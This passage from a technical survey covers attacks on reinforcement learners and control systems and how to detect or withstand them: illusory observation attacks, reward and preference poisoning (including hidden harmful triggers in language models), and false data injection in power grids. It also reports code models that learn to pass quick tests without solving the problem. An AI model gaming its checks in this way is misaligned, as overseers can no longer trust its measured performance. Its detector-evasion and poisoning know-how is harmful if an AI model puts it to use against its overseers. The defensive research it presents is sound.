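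On HalfCheetah the detector flagged 3.1% of normal runs but none of the illusory ones, so the attacked readings looked more regular than real ones. If nobody is attacking, 100 runs in a row without a false alarm should happen only about 4% of the time, so a patient defender could treat a long stretch without alarms as weak evidence of an attack.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also built attacks with zero divergence, which show the agent a made-up run that obeys the normal physics and starts from an equally likely position. The errors in the observations can be any size. The detector flagged only about 3% of these attacks, which is its false-alarm rate and the result expected at zero divergence. The damage depended heavily on the robot. Hopper lost 29% of its normal return, while HalfCheetah lost nearly all of its return.

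### What the alarm is worth

The experiment generously treats an alarm as if it had undone the damage. Whenever the detector flags a run, Franzmeyer and colleagues set the attacker's gain for the whole run to zero. They call this a middle ground, since a real alarm might lead to no response or to the attacker's arrest. In the grid section's loud-or-quiet model, this corresponds to a fallback that causes no loss, which gives the attacker the strongest reason to stay quiet.

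In CartPole, for example, the agent earns 1 for every step that the pole stays up, so a return of 9 means that the pole falls after about nine steps. An alarm on the tenth step would count as a complete success in the experiment, but the pole would already be down. For a robot that can break when it falls, the useful figure is the share of attacks caught before the fall, which the paper doesn't report.

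When there is no attack, the detector reduces the agent's return only slightly. Even if every false alarm erased the return from an entire run, the agent would lose about 3% of its normal return. Worst-case training reduced the return of Li and colleagues' robots by ten to twenty times as much, although their improved method reduces it by at most 7%.

The agents with detectors had no robust training, so the experiment didn't measure how much an illusory attack would harm a robust agent. Franzmeyer and colleagues list "robustified policies that incorporate detectors" as future work. They show that finding the best such policy is intractable, even for a defender who knows the attacker's policy. The attacker can base each false reading on everything the agent has observed and done so far, so the number of situations the agent has to consider grows without limit.

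### Can people notice the attack?

In a small study by Franzmeyer and colleagues, ten graduate students watched an introductory video of Pendulum and one of CartPole, both in normal operation. They then judged 42 short clips, marking any in which the system seemed different from the one in the introduction. They did not know that the study was about attacks.

| Clip | Share marked as different |
|---|---|
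| No attack | 34% |
| Unrestricted learned attack | 81% |
| Simpler unrestricted attack (CartPole only) | 83% |
| Illusory attack | 32% |

The students could clearly see the unrestricted attacks, but they marked illusory attacks about as often as normal clips. They marked a third of the normal clips, a false-alarm rate far too high for a real operator. The CartPole clips were only ten frames long, and the students had no training or experience with either machine.

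The study is also too small to show that people can't see illusory attacks at all. Even if we treat every judgement as independent, the results are compatible with people marking illusory attacks ten percentage points more often than normal clips. An engineer who has watched the same machine for years might do better, particularly with longer recordings.

### Ignoring the observation

The one-step example from the first section shows what a robust policy can add. The agent has to choose the action that suits one of two states, a rarer one (probability 1/3) or a more common one. If a wrong action earns nothing, the average returns imply that the right action earns 2 in the rarer state and 1/2 in the common one.

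An agent can ignore the observation and always act as if the rarer state were true. It then earns 2 in a third of all runs, or 2/3 on average, whatever the attacker displays.

| Policy | No attack | Undetectable attack | Unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the observation | 1 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Always act for the rarer state | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A perfect detector alone raises the worst case only to 1/6, while changing the policy raises it to 2/3 with no detector at all.

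Adding the detector to the better policy doesn't raise the guarantee. Suppose the attacker shows the common state in 40% of the cases where the rarer one is true, and the rarer state in 20% of the cases where the common one is true. Each state then appears exactly as often as usual, so the attack is undetectable. Acting for the rarer state earns more on average when the agent sees that state, and the same as the other action when it sees the common one. Always acting for the rarer state therefore earns 2/3, and no other policy earns more against this attack.

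The detector does help a defender who expects attacks only some of the time. Without it, an agent that trusts its observations earns less than one that ignores them once attacks occur in more than a third of runs. A perfect detector that forces the attacker to use the undetectable attack raises this threshold slightly, to 40%.

Even the unrestricted attack takes time to detect here. Each run provides a third of a bit of evidence on average, so raising the odds of an attack a hundredfold takes about 20 runs. An agent that trusts its observations earns nothing during those runs.

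A walking robot can't ignore its sensors so completely, but it could use a slower gait that keeps it upright when some readings are wrong. This would limit the damage from attacks that a detector misses. Nobody has measured in these experiments how much return the robot would lose by doing so.

### The least detectable attack for a given loss

*Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, by Russo and Proutiere, studies the trade-off between an attack's damage and its detectability. The attacker replaces the agent's actions. The agent sees the true states but not the replacement actions, and it calculates its reward from the action it intended, so the reward can't directly reveal the attack.

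The defender doesn't know when an attack might begin. It wants to detect the change quickly, but without raising false alarms too often. How quickly it can do so depends on the information rate, which is the average divergence that the attack produces per step:

$$I=\mathbb{E}\left[D\big(P^{\text{attacked}}(s'\mid s,a)\,\|\,P^{\text{normal}}(s'\mid s,a)\big)\right]$$

The expectation is over the states and intended actions that occur during the attack. If the defender accepts one false alarm every T steps on average, and T is large, then

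$$\text{average detection delay}\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\ln T}{I}$$

in the worst case. The CUSUM rule comes close to this limit when the defender knows what the attack looks like. With one false alarm per 10,000 steps, an information rate of 0.2 gives a delay of about 46 steps, and a rate of 0.01 gives about 920.

Limiting the size of the changes does not reliably limit the information rate, because a large change in a noisy system can be harder to detect than a small change in a system with little noise. Russo and Proutiere illustrate this with a simulated warehouse that orders stock to meet uncertain demand. They compared two attacks that reduced its performance by similar amounts. The attack designed around the information rate took roughly three times as long to detect as the one designed around the size of the changes. They also found that attackers generally do better when they randomise.

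Their most useful result for a defender is a way to start from a level of damage, for example an average reward of 5 instead of 10, and find the attack that causes at least this much damage with the lowest information rate. This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Solving it for different levels of damage gives a curve for each policy, and the defender can compare the curves before choosing a policy.

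Suppose, with invented numbers, that one policy earns 10 per step and an attacker can reduce this to 5 at an information rate of 0.01. Another policy earns 9.9, but reducing it to 5 requires a rate of 0.2. Such an attack takes about 4,600 points from the first policy before the alarm, and about 230 from the second. The second policy earns 0.1 less per step when there is no attack, but it earns more overall if attacks come more often than about once in 44,000 steps.

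A defender who relies on the curve can be slightly overconfident. To make the problem solvable, Russo and Proutiere replace the information rate with an upper bound, so the true rate of the least detectable attack may be lower than they calculate, and detection may take longer. In some physical plants, engineers can bound the hidden damage itself.

Russo and Proutiere also argue that when an attacker controls the actions, a robust policy may not exist and detection may be the better option. Their evidence is that an upper limit on the damage depends on the system but not on the agent's policy. This is suggestive at best, because the limit is very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent cannot lose more than 100 points, but the formula gives a limit of 19,800. The grid with replaced moves supports their conclusion better, because every policy there has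 the same value.

### Newer results on detection

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated moon lander. Corrupted observations and sudden changes in the system's behaviour were fairly easy to detect. The detector that Franzmeyer and colleagues used did best when the lander's physics changed, but it was slow to raise the alarm. For delayed observations, according to the paper, detection scores mean little without the false-alarm rate and the detection time. The anomalies resemble faults more than attacks designed to evade a detector, so the detectors would probably do worse against a deliberate attacker.

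On a simulated power system, *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found that false observations were statistically distinguishable from true ones over a long record. An attacker who had to evade detection could change considerably less, and so did less damage. It is difficult for the defender to recognise a few false readings among many true ones without raising so many false alarms that operators start to ignore them.

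The choice of what to monitor also matters. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) studied teams of simulated agents that have to complete a task while staying within safety limits. Falsifying what a few agents observed made the team break those limits much more often, while its task reward stayed close to normal. A detector that watched only the reward would have missed the attack, so the defender would need to monitor safety violations directly.

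## A learner whose rewards are falsified

The simulated robots had finished training before the attack began. Reward poisoning, which falsifies rewards during training, can do harm that outlasts the attack. Researchers often study it in the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among K options without knowing their average rewards.

Suppose a company has two versions of a help page. Version A solves the problem for 60% of visitors and version B for 50%, but the company doesn't know this. It shows each visitor one version and receives a report of 1 ("solved") or 0 ("not solved"). The usual measure of failure is regret, the reward that the agent gives up by not choosing the best option every time:

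$$R(T)=T\mu^*-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

Here T is the number of rounds, μ* is the average reward of the best option, and r_t is the true reward in round t, even if the reported reward is different. With a million visitors, showing everyone version B gives a regret of 100,000.

The upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) is a classic way to keep regret low. In round t, it picks the option with the highest value of

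$$\hat\mu_i+\sqrt{\frac{8\ln t}{N_i}}$$

where μ̂_i is the average reported reward of option i and N_i is the number of times the agent has tried it. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent tries the option more often. An option that looks bad gets another try only when its bonus has grown enough to make up the difference. Because ln t grows so slowly, this happens less and less often, and regret grows only in proportion to log T. In the example, ignoring chance variation, the rule shows version B to about 9,000 of the million visitors, for a regret of about 900.

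### How little falsification is enough

*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker that intercepts the reward reports. The attacker sees which option the agent chose and what the reward was, and can replace the reward with any number from 0 to 1. It leaves the rewards for its favourite option unchanged and reports 0 for all the others.

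An attacker who favours version B makes version A seem never to work by reporting its successes as failures. UCB then tries A only about 420 times, and the attacker has to falsify only the 250 or so successes. Almost everyone else sees B, so the regret is nearly 100,000.

Rangi and colleagues prove that this attack forces regret proportional to T on any learner whose normal regret is of order log T, and that the expected amount of falsification is also only of order log T. The attacker needs so little because it only has to act when the learner tries one of the other options, and a good learner rarely retries options that look bad. The faster a learner normally drops bad options, the less falsification the attacker needs to make it drop the best one.

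They also prove that UCB withstands any attack of a smaller order. After a large enough number of rounds t, UCB has tried every option at least ln(t/2) times, whatever rewards it has seen, which is at least 13 tries after a million rounds. If an option has been tried N times and the attacker changes its rewards by c in total, its average moves by at most c/N. If c is smaller than both N and ln t, this shift is smaller than the bonus, so the bonus still covers the error.

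"Order log T" leaves out a constant, which can be large, so the number of rewards an attacker has to falsify is not simply ln T, which is about 14 for a million rounds. In the help-page example, the guarantee covers a total change of less than 14, while the attack makes a total change of about 250. The theorems don't establish what happens between those two amounts.

### Is there anything to detect?

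Hundreds of failures in a row would look suspicious to anyone who expects a help page to work sometimes. An attacker who knows the two averages can instead turn only one in three of A's successes into a failure. Version A then appears to work for 40% of visitors, and UCB tries it about 9,000 times. The attacker has to falsify about 1,800 reports instead of 250, but the regret is still about 99,000.

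These reports look the same as they would if version A really worked for 40% of visitors, so no test on the reports alone can reveal the attack. The detectors in the earlier sections compared new data with a record of normal operation. A company with two new help pages has no such record, because it is still trying to find out the averages.

More cautious learners can withstand more falsification than UCB. Rangi and colleagues describe one from 2020 that keeps regret to order √T + C log T if it knows C, the maximum total change the attacker can make to the rewards. Without an attack, its regret grows like √T, faster than UCB's log T. But no learner that relies only on reported rewards can guarantee regret below order C. If the attacker can change every reward, regret grows in proportion to T, and the best defence is no better than choosing at random.

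### Checking some of the rewards

The company could phone some of the visitors and ask whether the page helped. Rangi and colleagues assume that the agent can verify any reward in this way, at a cost. Their simplest defence, Secure-ETC ("explore then commit"), tries all the options and verifies every reward until it is confident which option is best. It then chooses that option in every remaining round and ignores the reports.

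The agent stops exploring when its chance of being wrong is at most 1 in T. A wrong choice could lose at most T, so this possibility adds no more than 1 to the expected regret. The expected number of checks is of order

$$\sum_{i\neq i^*}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i^2}$$

where Δ_i is the gap between the average rewards of option i and the best option i*. The regret is of order log T, whatever the attacker does.

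If the company knows that the gap between its two pages is ten percentage points, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 1,400 checks per page are enough for a million visitors.

| Rule | Attack | Reports falsified | Rewards checked | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | None | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| UCB | Hide all of A's successes | 250 | 0 | 100,000 |
| UCB | Hide a third of A's successes | 1,800 | 0 | 99,000 |
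| Secure-ETC | Any | Any number | 2,800 | 140 |

A learner that doesn't know the gap has to keep testing whether it has seen enough, so it needs somewhat more checks.

To keep total regret at order log T over T rounds, any method needs at least order log T checks. Suppose the attacker reports 0 for every reward that the agent doesn't verify, so the agent learns only from its checks. To meet that regret bound, the agent's chance of choosing wrongly in a typical round has to fall to about (log T)/T. Each check can reduce that chance only by a constant factor, so the number of checks has to grow like log T.

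Secure-ETC has a small chance of exploring until the last round. Rangi and colleagues also offer Secure-UCB, which has no separate phases. It applies a version of the UCB rule to verified rewards and stops checking an option after about 1,200 ln T/Δ² checks, where Δ is a cautious estimate of the smallest gap. The number of checks again grows at the best possible rate, but the constant is so large that the limit in the help-page example is about 1.7 million checks, so Secure-UCB would check all one million reports.

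Neither defence tries to recognise an attack, so neither can raise a false alarm, and an attacker gains nothing by being stealthy. The guarantee comes entirely from data that the attacker cannot alter. The drawback is that the company has to make its 2,800 phone calls even if nobody ever attacks.

The company could instead use phone calls to detect attacks, by checking a random 1% of all reports against the customers' answers. This would expose the cruder attack with a probability of about 92% before UCB gave up on version A, and the subtler one almost certainly. But it would take 10,000 calls over the million visitors, and after an alarm the company would still have to find out which page is better. In this example, learning from verified rewards takes fewer checks than looking for an attacker, but it depends on the averages staying the same. If version B improved after the company had committed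 to A, Secure-ETC would never detect the change.

### When the number of checks is capped

Another result from Rangi and colleagues seems to contradict their finding that Secure-ETC recovers fully with order log T checks. If the agent can make at most B checks and the attacker can falsify every unchecked reward, regret can be at least of order T√(K/B). They conclude that full recovery is impossible unless B grows in proportion to T.

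The two theorems differ in whether the gap or the cap on checks is set first. In the positive result, the gap is set first, and the agent can make as many checks as that gap requires. The result limits only the average number of checks, so a single run may need more. The negative result starts with the cap and then uses a gap too small to detect reliably with that many checks. In the proof, one option is better than the others by ¼√(K/B). With two options and 10,000 checks, that is about a third of a percentage point, while the typical chance error in comparing two averages of 5,000 checks each is one percentage point.

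A company that cares only about gaps of ten points or more can therefore cap its checks at 2,800. If the gap is only a third of a point, the company may choose the wrong page, but that mistake would lose at most 3,500 solved problems over a million visitors.

*Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, 2026) proves that when several agents learn together with a capped number of checks, regret no longer depends on how much the attacker falsifies once the cap exceeds a constant times K log(·)/Δ². This holds even if the attacker falsifies nearly all the unverified feedback. Agents recommend options to each other and attach a confidence interval calculated only from verified rewards, so that the others can ignore poorly supported recommendations. In simulations with 20 options, regret fell sharply once the cap passed the threshold. The threshold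 can be large. With ten agents, 10,000 rounds, five kinds of reward and a gap Δ of 0.1, the formula gives about 40,000 checks for 100,000 choices at a 5% failure probability, even before multiplying by the unspecified constant.

If the attacker is weaker, a few checks can help even when they are too few to identify the best option. Rangi and colleagues consider an attacker who must decide what to falsify before seeing which option the agent picks, and who can change rewards by at most C in total. Their method for this case, Secure-BARBAR, spends its checks first. It then uses later, unverified rewards too, but doesn't let them move an option's average far from the verified one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the part of the regret due to the attack is at most

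$$\min\{C,\;T/\sqrt{B}\}$$

For a million rounds, this gives:

| Attacker's total C | No checks | 100 checks | 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The checks limit the damage from a large attack but don't improve the bound against a small one. The table shows only growth rates. The proof also adds a term of at most B for losses during the checks, and its constants are so large that for a million rounds the full bound exceeds the greatest possible loss. The paper outlines a similar method for an attacker who sees each choice before acting, but it works only if the agent knows C.

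### Rewards in longer tasks

In full reinforcement learning, an action also affects which states the agent reaches next. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, find that this makes attacks harder in one respect. If rewards must stay within fixed limits, an attacker who can only falsify rewards or only change actions cannot be sure of success. An attacker who can do both can force any policy on any learner with the best possible regret rate, using a total amount of manipulation of order √T. If rewards have no limits, falsifying them is enough, and the total manipulation needed is at most of order √T.

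*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) proposes a defence that needs no verified rewards. The defence assumes that the attacker changes the rewards as little as possible to make a particular policy look best by a fixed margin. Such an attacker stops making an alternative look worse once it trails by exactly that margin. If the agent sees several alternatives trailing by exactly the same margin, it can suspect that the attacker pushed them there. It then considers every set of true rewards that could have led to the rewards it sees, and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case.

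In their four-state example, the best policy scores 0.34, the attacker's policy −0.42 and the defence 0.03, so the defence recovers about 60% of the loss. (The figure's caption gives −0.42 as the attacker's score under the false rewards, but the comparison that follows makes sense only if it is the score under the true rewards.) The defence is weak because it assumes that the attacker changes the rewards as little as possible. An attacker who knows about the defence could change them slightly more to give each alternative a different margin, which would remove most of the clues.

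### Human preferences and automatic graders

Developers often have people compare two answers to the same question, then train a language model to be more likely to give answers like the preferred one. An attacker can poison this data by flipping some of the preference labels. *SAFER* (2025) cites 2024 findings that poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to plant a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, and that flipping 0.3% was enough to manipulate a model. Some annotators may themselves be attackers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes earlier work showing that standard training can reward annotators for misreporting what they prefer.

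With a fixed dataset, the share of false labels matters more than a threshold like log T. A bandit learner stops trying an option that looks bad, so it stops collecting honest evidence about that option, whereas a model trained on a fixed dataset uses all the comparisons, and the honest ones keep moving it away from the attacker's target. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, show for a simplified model that each flipped label can offset only a limited amount of this effect, so the number of flips must grow at least in proportion to it. They also cite an earlier result that an attacker who adds false comparisons needs a number proportional to the size of the dataset.

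Yang, Xu and Lai also propose a defence without verification, in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). It assumes that the attacker flips at most K labels, and removes the K comparisons whose flipping would affect training most, whether or not anyone has flipped them. They report that this helps most when the attacker concentrates on those comparisons. Their guarantee limits how far the defence and the remaining false labels together can shift the training gradient, but the explicit formula for this limit is never smaller than the most that K flips could shift it with no defence.

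Without verified data, it may even be impossible to tell who is lying. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on comparisons from several annotators while learning how far to trust each one. If an annotator consistently gives the wrong answer, the method reverses that person's labels and learns from them. But the data fit equally well if the method mistakes honest annotators for liars, and liars for honest annotators, and learns the reverse of the true reward. The method therefore assumes that reliable annotators outnumber hostile ones. In simulations where this was true, it chose the right direction about 99% of the time. A few comparisons with verified answers could identify the right direction without that assumption.

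Similar problems arise even when no outsider interferes. Developers train models to write code by rewarding programs that pass a few quick tests, and a model can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) illustrates how the measured reward can rise while true performance falls. A more thorough test would expose the cheating but requires too many resources to run every time.

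Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied which programs to test thoroughly. The training method they used has the model write a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Cheating therefore gets the strongest reinforcement when few other answers in the group pass, so they check those groups first. They give a caught cheat a lower score than an honest failure. In one setting, a pass scores 3.5 and a failure 0.5. If all the passes in a group are cheats, rescoring them at 0.5 makes every answer equal, so the model learns nothing from the group. Rescoring them at −2.5 makes it learn to avoid cheating as strongly as it would otherwise have learned to cheat.

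The models initially cheated in about a quarter of their answers. On programming problems, with a budget for checking a third of the passing answers, the method brought cheating close to zero within about ten training steps. When randomly chosen groups were checked under the same budget rule, the models ended up cheating in 36% to 52% of their answers. On arithmetic puzzles, the method came within about two percentage points of the accuracy achieved by checking every pass, with 28% as many checks. These results depend on the thorough test being reliable. If the model learns to fool that test as well, the checks will reward the cheating they are supposed to prevent.

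## Physical systems with compromised sensors

A company can phone its visitors to check a reward, but a power grid or a factory rarely has a source of data that is certain to be safe. It often has more sensors than it needs, though. If the attacker controls only some of them, the defender can compare the readings without knowing in advance which sensors are compromised.

### Three thermometers in one room

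Suppose three thermometers hang in the same room and their readings agree exactly unless someone falsifies them. The room is at 19 degrees, and the attacker wants the heating controller to act as if the room were at 24.

| Thermometers falsified | Readings | Majority | Do the readings disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19, 19, 19 | 19 | No |
| 1 | 24, 19, 19 | 19 | Yes |
| 2 | 24, 24, 19 | 24 | Yes |
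| 3 | 24, 24, 24 | 24 | No |

When three sensors measure a room's temperature, taking the majority corrects one false reading. If two sensors give the same false reading, the majority is wrong, but the disagreement with the third still shows that there is an attack. If all three falsely read 24 degrees, the attack can't be detected from the readings, because a room that really was at 24 degrees would produce the same ones.

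Error-correcting codes have the same limits. To send one bit over an unreliable line, a sender can repeat it three times, as 000 or 111. These codewords differ in three places, so their Hamming distance is 3. One flipped bit leaves the message closer to the right codeword. Two flipped bits bring it closer to the wrong one, but the receiver can still see that the message isn't a codeword. Three flipped bits turn one codeword into the other. If any two codewords in a code differ in at least d places, the receiver can correct any number of errors below d/2 and detect up to d − 1.

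### Sensors that measure different things

Most systems have sensors for different quantities, and the defender needs a model to compare them. The simplest model is

$$y = Cx + a$$

Here x is the state, y is the list of readings, and the matrix C converts the state into what honest sensors would show. The attack a is zero for every honest sensor and can take any value for the others. A second equation, x(t+1) = Ax(t), describes how the state changes, which lets the defender also use earlier readings. For example, two successive readings from a position sensor give the speed, which the sensor doesn't measure directly.

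Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation*, apply the coding argument to this model. They treat everything that one sensor reports over a period as a single symbol, and the full set of honest reports from one starting state as a codeword. Let θ be the smallest number such that any θ of the p sensors are enough to work out the state. Two different states can then agree on at most θ − 1 sensors, so they differ on at least p − θ + 1. The defender can therefore correct k false sensors if

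$$k<\frac{p-\theta+1}{2}$$

and can detect an attack on up to p − θ. For the three thermometers, θ is 1, which gives one correction and two detections, as in the table.

Mishra and colleagues' main example has five sensors, any two of which are enough to determine the system's state. The distance is 4, so the defender can correct one false sensor and detect up to three. A metal rod illustrates why the defender can't correct two. Suppose the rod's temperature changes steadily from one end to the other and five sensors are evenly spaced along it. Any two readings are then enough to calculate the temperature everywhere on the rod.

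| | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Sensor 4 | Sensor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A: the same temperature throughout | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| State B: one degree warmer at each sensor | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |
| Readings the defender receives | 20 | 20 | 20 | 23 | 24 |

The readings fit state A if the attacker falsified sensors 4 and 5, and fit state B equally well if the attacker falsified sensors 2 and 3. Whichever state the defender chooses will be wrong in one of the two cases, so neither more computing power nor a better design can solve the problem.

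A detector does better, because it raises an alarm when the five readings don't lie on a straight line. Even an attacker who controls three sensors can't avoid an alarm, since the two honest readings fix the line and any false reading would have to lie on it. An attacker who controls four sensors can avoid one by choosing any line through the one honest reading.

### The limit of half the sensors

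Because θ is at least 1, the defender can never correct an attack on half the sensors or more. With ten sensors, it can correct an attack on at most four, and only if each sensor is enough to work out the state by itself. If working out the state takes four sensors, and any four will do, the defender can correct an attack on three and detect one on six.

This limit applies to a defender who wants the exact state, whatever the attack. A longer paper by Mishra and colleagues, *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015), sets out the assumptions. The attacker controls a fixed set of up to k sensors, and the defender doesn't know which. The attacker knows the model, can make those sensors report any values, and has unlimited computing power. (In that paper θ is the number of sensors the defender can do without, so the five-sensor example has θ = 3.) The exact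 limit applies to sensors without noise. It also assumes that the defender has no protected sensor and no other information about the state, either of which could settle the choice between A and B.

With noise, even uncompromised thermometers give slightly different readings, so a simple majority no longer works. Mishra and colleagues instead look for a group of p − k sensors whose readings are consistent with each other over a long period. To correct the state, they run a detector on one group after another. The detector estimates the state with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy readings with a model, and checks whether the errors are as small as they should be. A group that passes may still contain a compromised sensor, but its false readings can't have made the average error noticeably larger than normal.

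They prove that in the long run the error is almost as small as the worst-case error of a defender who knows which sensors are false. No defender can guarantee a smaller error, because the attacker can always make its sensors report zero, which leaves only p − k useful sensors.

In a simulation with five sensors, two of them false, only one of the ten possible groups passed the test, and it was the one with no false sensors. The number of groups grows quickly, reaching 3,003 with 15 sensors, five of them false. At that size, a search that used each failed group to rule out others was about ten times faster than trying them one by one.

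### Why detection reaches about twice as far

In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) prove a similar result for attackers who can also interfere with the physical process, for instance by opening a valve. They count every state variable and every measurement as a component the attacker might affect. An attack is identifiable if the defender can work out which components it affects. They show that an unidentifiable attack on k components exists exactly when an undetectable attack on at most 2k components exists.

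To see why, suppose that two different attacks on k components produce the same readings. Subtracting one from the other gives an attack on at most 2k components that has no effect on the readings. The argument also works in reverse, because the defender can't distinguish half of an undetectable attack from the other half with its signs reversed. On the rod, for example, changing sensors 2 to 5 so that the readings for state A become those for state B is an undetectable attack on four sensors. Starting from A and making only the changes to sensors 4 and 5 gives the same readings as starting from B and undoing the changes to sensors 2 and 3.

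If the smallest undetectable attack affects d components, the defender can detect every attack on up to d − 1 of them but can identify every attack only below d/2. With d = 9, it can detect attacks on eight components and identify attacks on four. (A similar factor of two appears for image classifiers.)

If the attacker controls fewer than d/2 components, a defender with a good enough method can recover from the attack, and an alarm adds little. Between d/2 and d − 1, a detector can raise an alarm about an error that would otherwise stay hidden. With d or more components, the attacker can stay hidden if they are the right ones. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has to compromise about twice as many components as one who only wants to prevent recovery. This supports McMahan and colleagues' advice to improve detection, as long as the defender has a fallback that works without knowing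 the true state.

Finding d can be hard. To confirm that every attack on k components is identifiable, Pasqualetti and colleagues' direct method checks every group of 2k components. For a system with 50 components and k = 3, that is almost 16 million groups.

### Attacks that no detector can see

An attack is undetectable if the system could have produced the same readings without it, perhaps from a different starting state. For example, a house might have only one thermometer, in the living room. An attacker hides a heater in the bedroom and a cooler in the living room. As the bedroom warms, heat leaks through the wall into the living room, and the cooler removes it exactly as fast as it arrives. The thermometer shows what it would have shown without the attack, while the bedroom keeps getting hotter.

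Control theorists call this kind of hidden motion zero dynamics, because it adds exactly zero to every reading. In some systems it dies away unless the attacker keeps driving it, as the bedroom cools once the heater is off. In others it grows by itself, so a small push can eventually do great damage. Pasqualetti and colleagues design one undetectable attack that destabilises a model power grid with three generators, and another that steals water from a reservoir in a model supply network and also falsifies measurements.

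A second thermometer in the bedroom would expose the heater, unless the attacker falsified that thermometer too. The defender might also switch the boiler on at random moments to see whether the living room reading responds. This can expose a replay attack, in which the attacker plays back old readings. But it doesn't expose the hidden heater, because the living room warms up as usual and the attack still adds nothing to the reading. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that such test signals never reveal an otherwise undetectable attack in a linear system, where the effects of the signal and the attack add up.

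The same proof covers random noise, so an attack that is undetectable without noise remains undetectable with it. Noise can also hide some attacks that would otherwise be detectable.

### False data in a power grid

Grid operators estimate the state of their network from a limited number of meters. The state consists of the phase angle at each bus (roughly, each substation). This angle is how far the alternating voltage at the bus runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference bus. The power on a line is approximately proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends.

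A program called a state estimator finds the angles x̂ that best fit the readings z, using a matrix H that describes the grid. A bad-data detector then raises an alarm if the mismatch z − Hx̂, called the residual, is too large. Lecture slides by Dán (2015) show that the estimate also feeds the programs that plan for equipment failures and calculate the best power flows. A false estimate can therefore lead an operator to take the wrong action.

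According to *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, people used to assume that the tests for faulty meters would stop malicious changes too. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids*, showed that this was wrong. If the attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, then, leaving out noise,

$$z+a = Hx+Hc = H(x+c)$$

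The new readings fit the false state x + c exactly as well as the uncorrupted readings fit x, so the estimate shifts by c and the residual doesn't change.

In a simplified example, a grid has three buses. Bus 1 is the reference, and the angles at buses 2 and 3 lag behind it by x₂ and x₃. Each unit of angle difference sends one megawatt (MW) along a line. The true state is x₂ = 20 and x₃ = 50, so the line from bus 1 to bus 3 carries 50 MW, which is above its safe limit of 45 MW. The attacker wants to hide this overload.

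| Meter | Formula | Honest reading | One meter falsified | Hidden attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1–2 | x₂ | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Line 1–3 | x₃ | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Line 2–3 | x₃ − x₂ | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Demand at bus 3 | 2x₃ − x₂ | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Largest residual | | 0 | 6.7 | 0 |

If the attacker falsifies only the meter on the overloaded line, the best fit still misses that reading by 6.7 MW, and a sensitive detector raises an alarm. The hidden attack, c = (0, −10), changes three meters so that all the readings fit a state in which the line carries a safe 40 MW. Any two of the four meters determine both angles, so the coding formula gives a distance of 3, and no attack on fewer than three meters can stay hidden.

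Kundur's lecture notes, *Cyber Security of the Smart Grid*, explain that Liu and colleagues studied two kinds of attacker, one who could reach only k specific meters and one who could choose any k. Liu and colleagues found efficient ways to construct attacks for both, and tested them on IEEE test systems, which are standard model grids. In a longer version of their paper with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) added attacks that also exploit the measurement errors a detector normally tolerates, and discussed practical constraints that make the attacks less effective.

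On the test grid with 14 buses, an attacker may need to falsify only four measurements to evade the usual bad-data detector, which looks at one snapshot of the grid at a time (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks*, 2011). The paper proposes a detector that also checks whether successive snapshots follow the physics of the generators. On the same grid, this detector can catch every attack on the measurements, provided that the defender has an exact measurement of at least one generator or bus angle. The attacker then has to make the false state change over time as a real grid would, which is much harder than making a single snapshot consistent.

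This result assumes noise-free readings and an accurate model of the generators. It also covers only false measurements, and the undetectable attack on the three-generator grid shows that physical interference can still escape detection. Pasqualetti and colleagues explain that operators relied on snapshots partly because communication links were slow and good dynamic models were hard to obtain. Newer sensors and faster links have made their approach more practical.

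### Protected meters

The defender can also protect some of the meters so that the attacker can't change their readings. A hidden attack then has to leave those readings as they are, which means that

$$H_P\,c = 0$$

where H_P contains the rows of H for the protected meters.

In the three-bus example, the attacker could falsify any of four combinations of three meters without leaving a residual. Protecting the meter on line 1–2 forces the first entry of c to be zero, which rules out three of the four combinations, but not the one that hides the overload. Protecting the meter on line 1–3 as well forces the second entry to be zero. The only hidden choice is then c = 0, which doesn't change the estimate.

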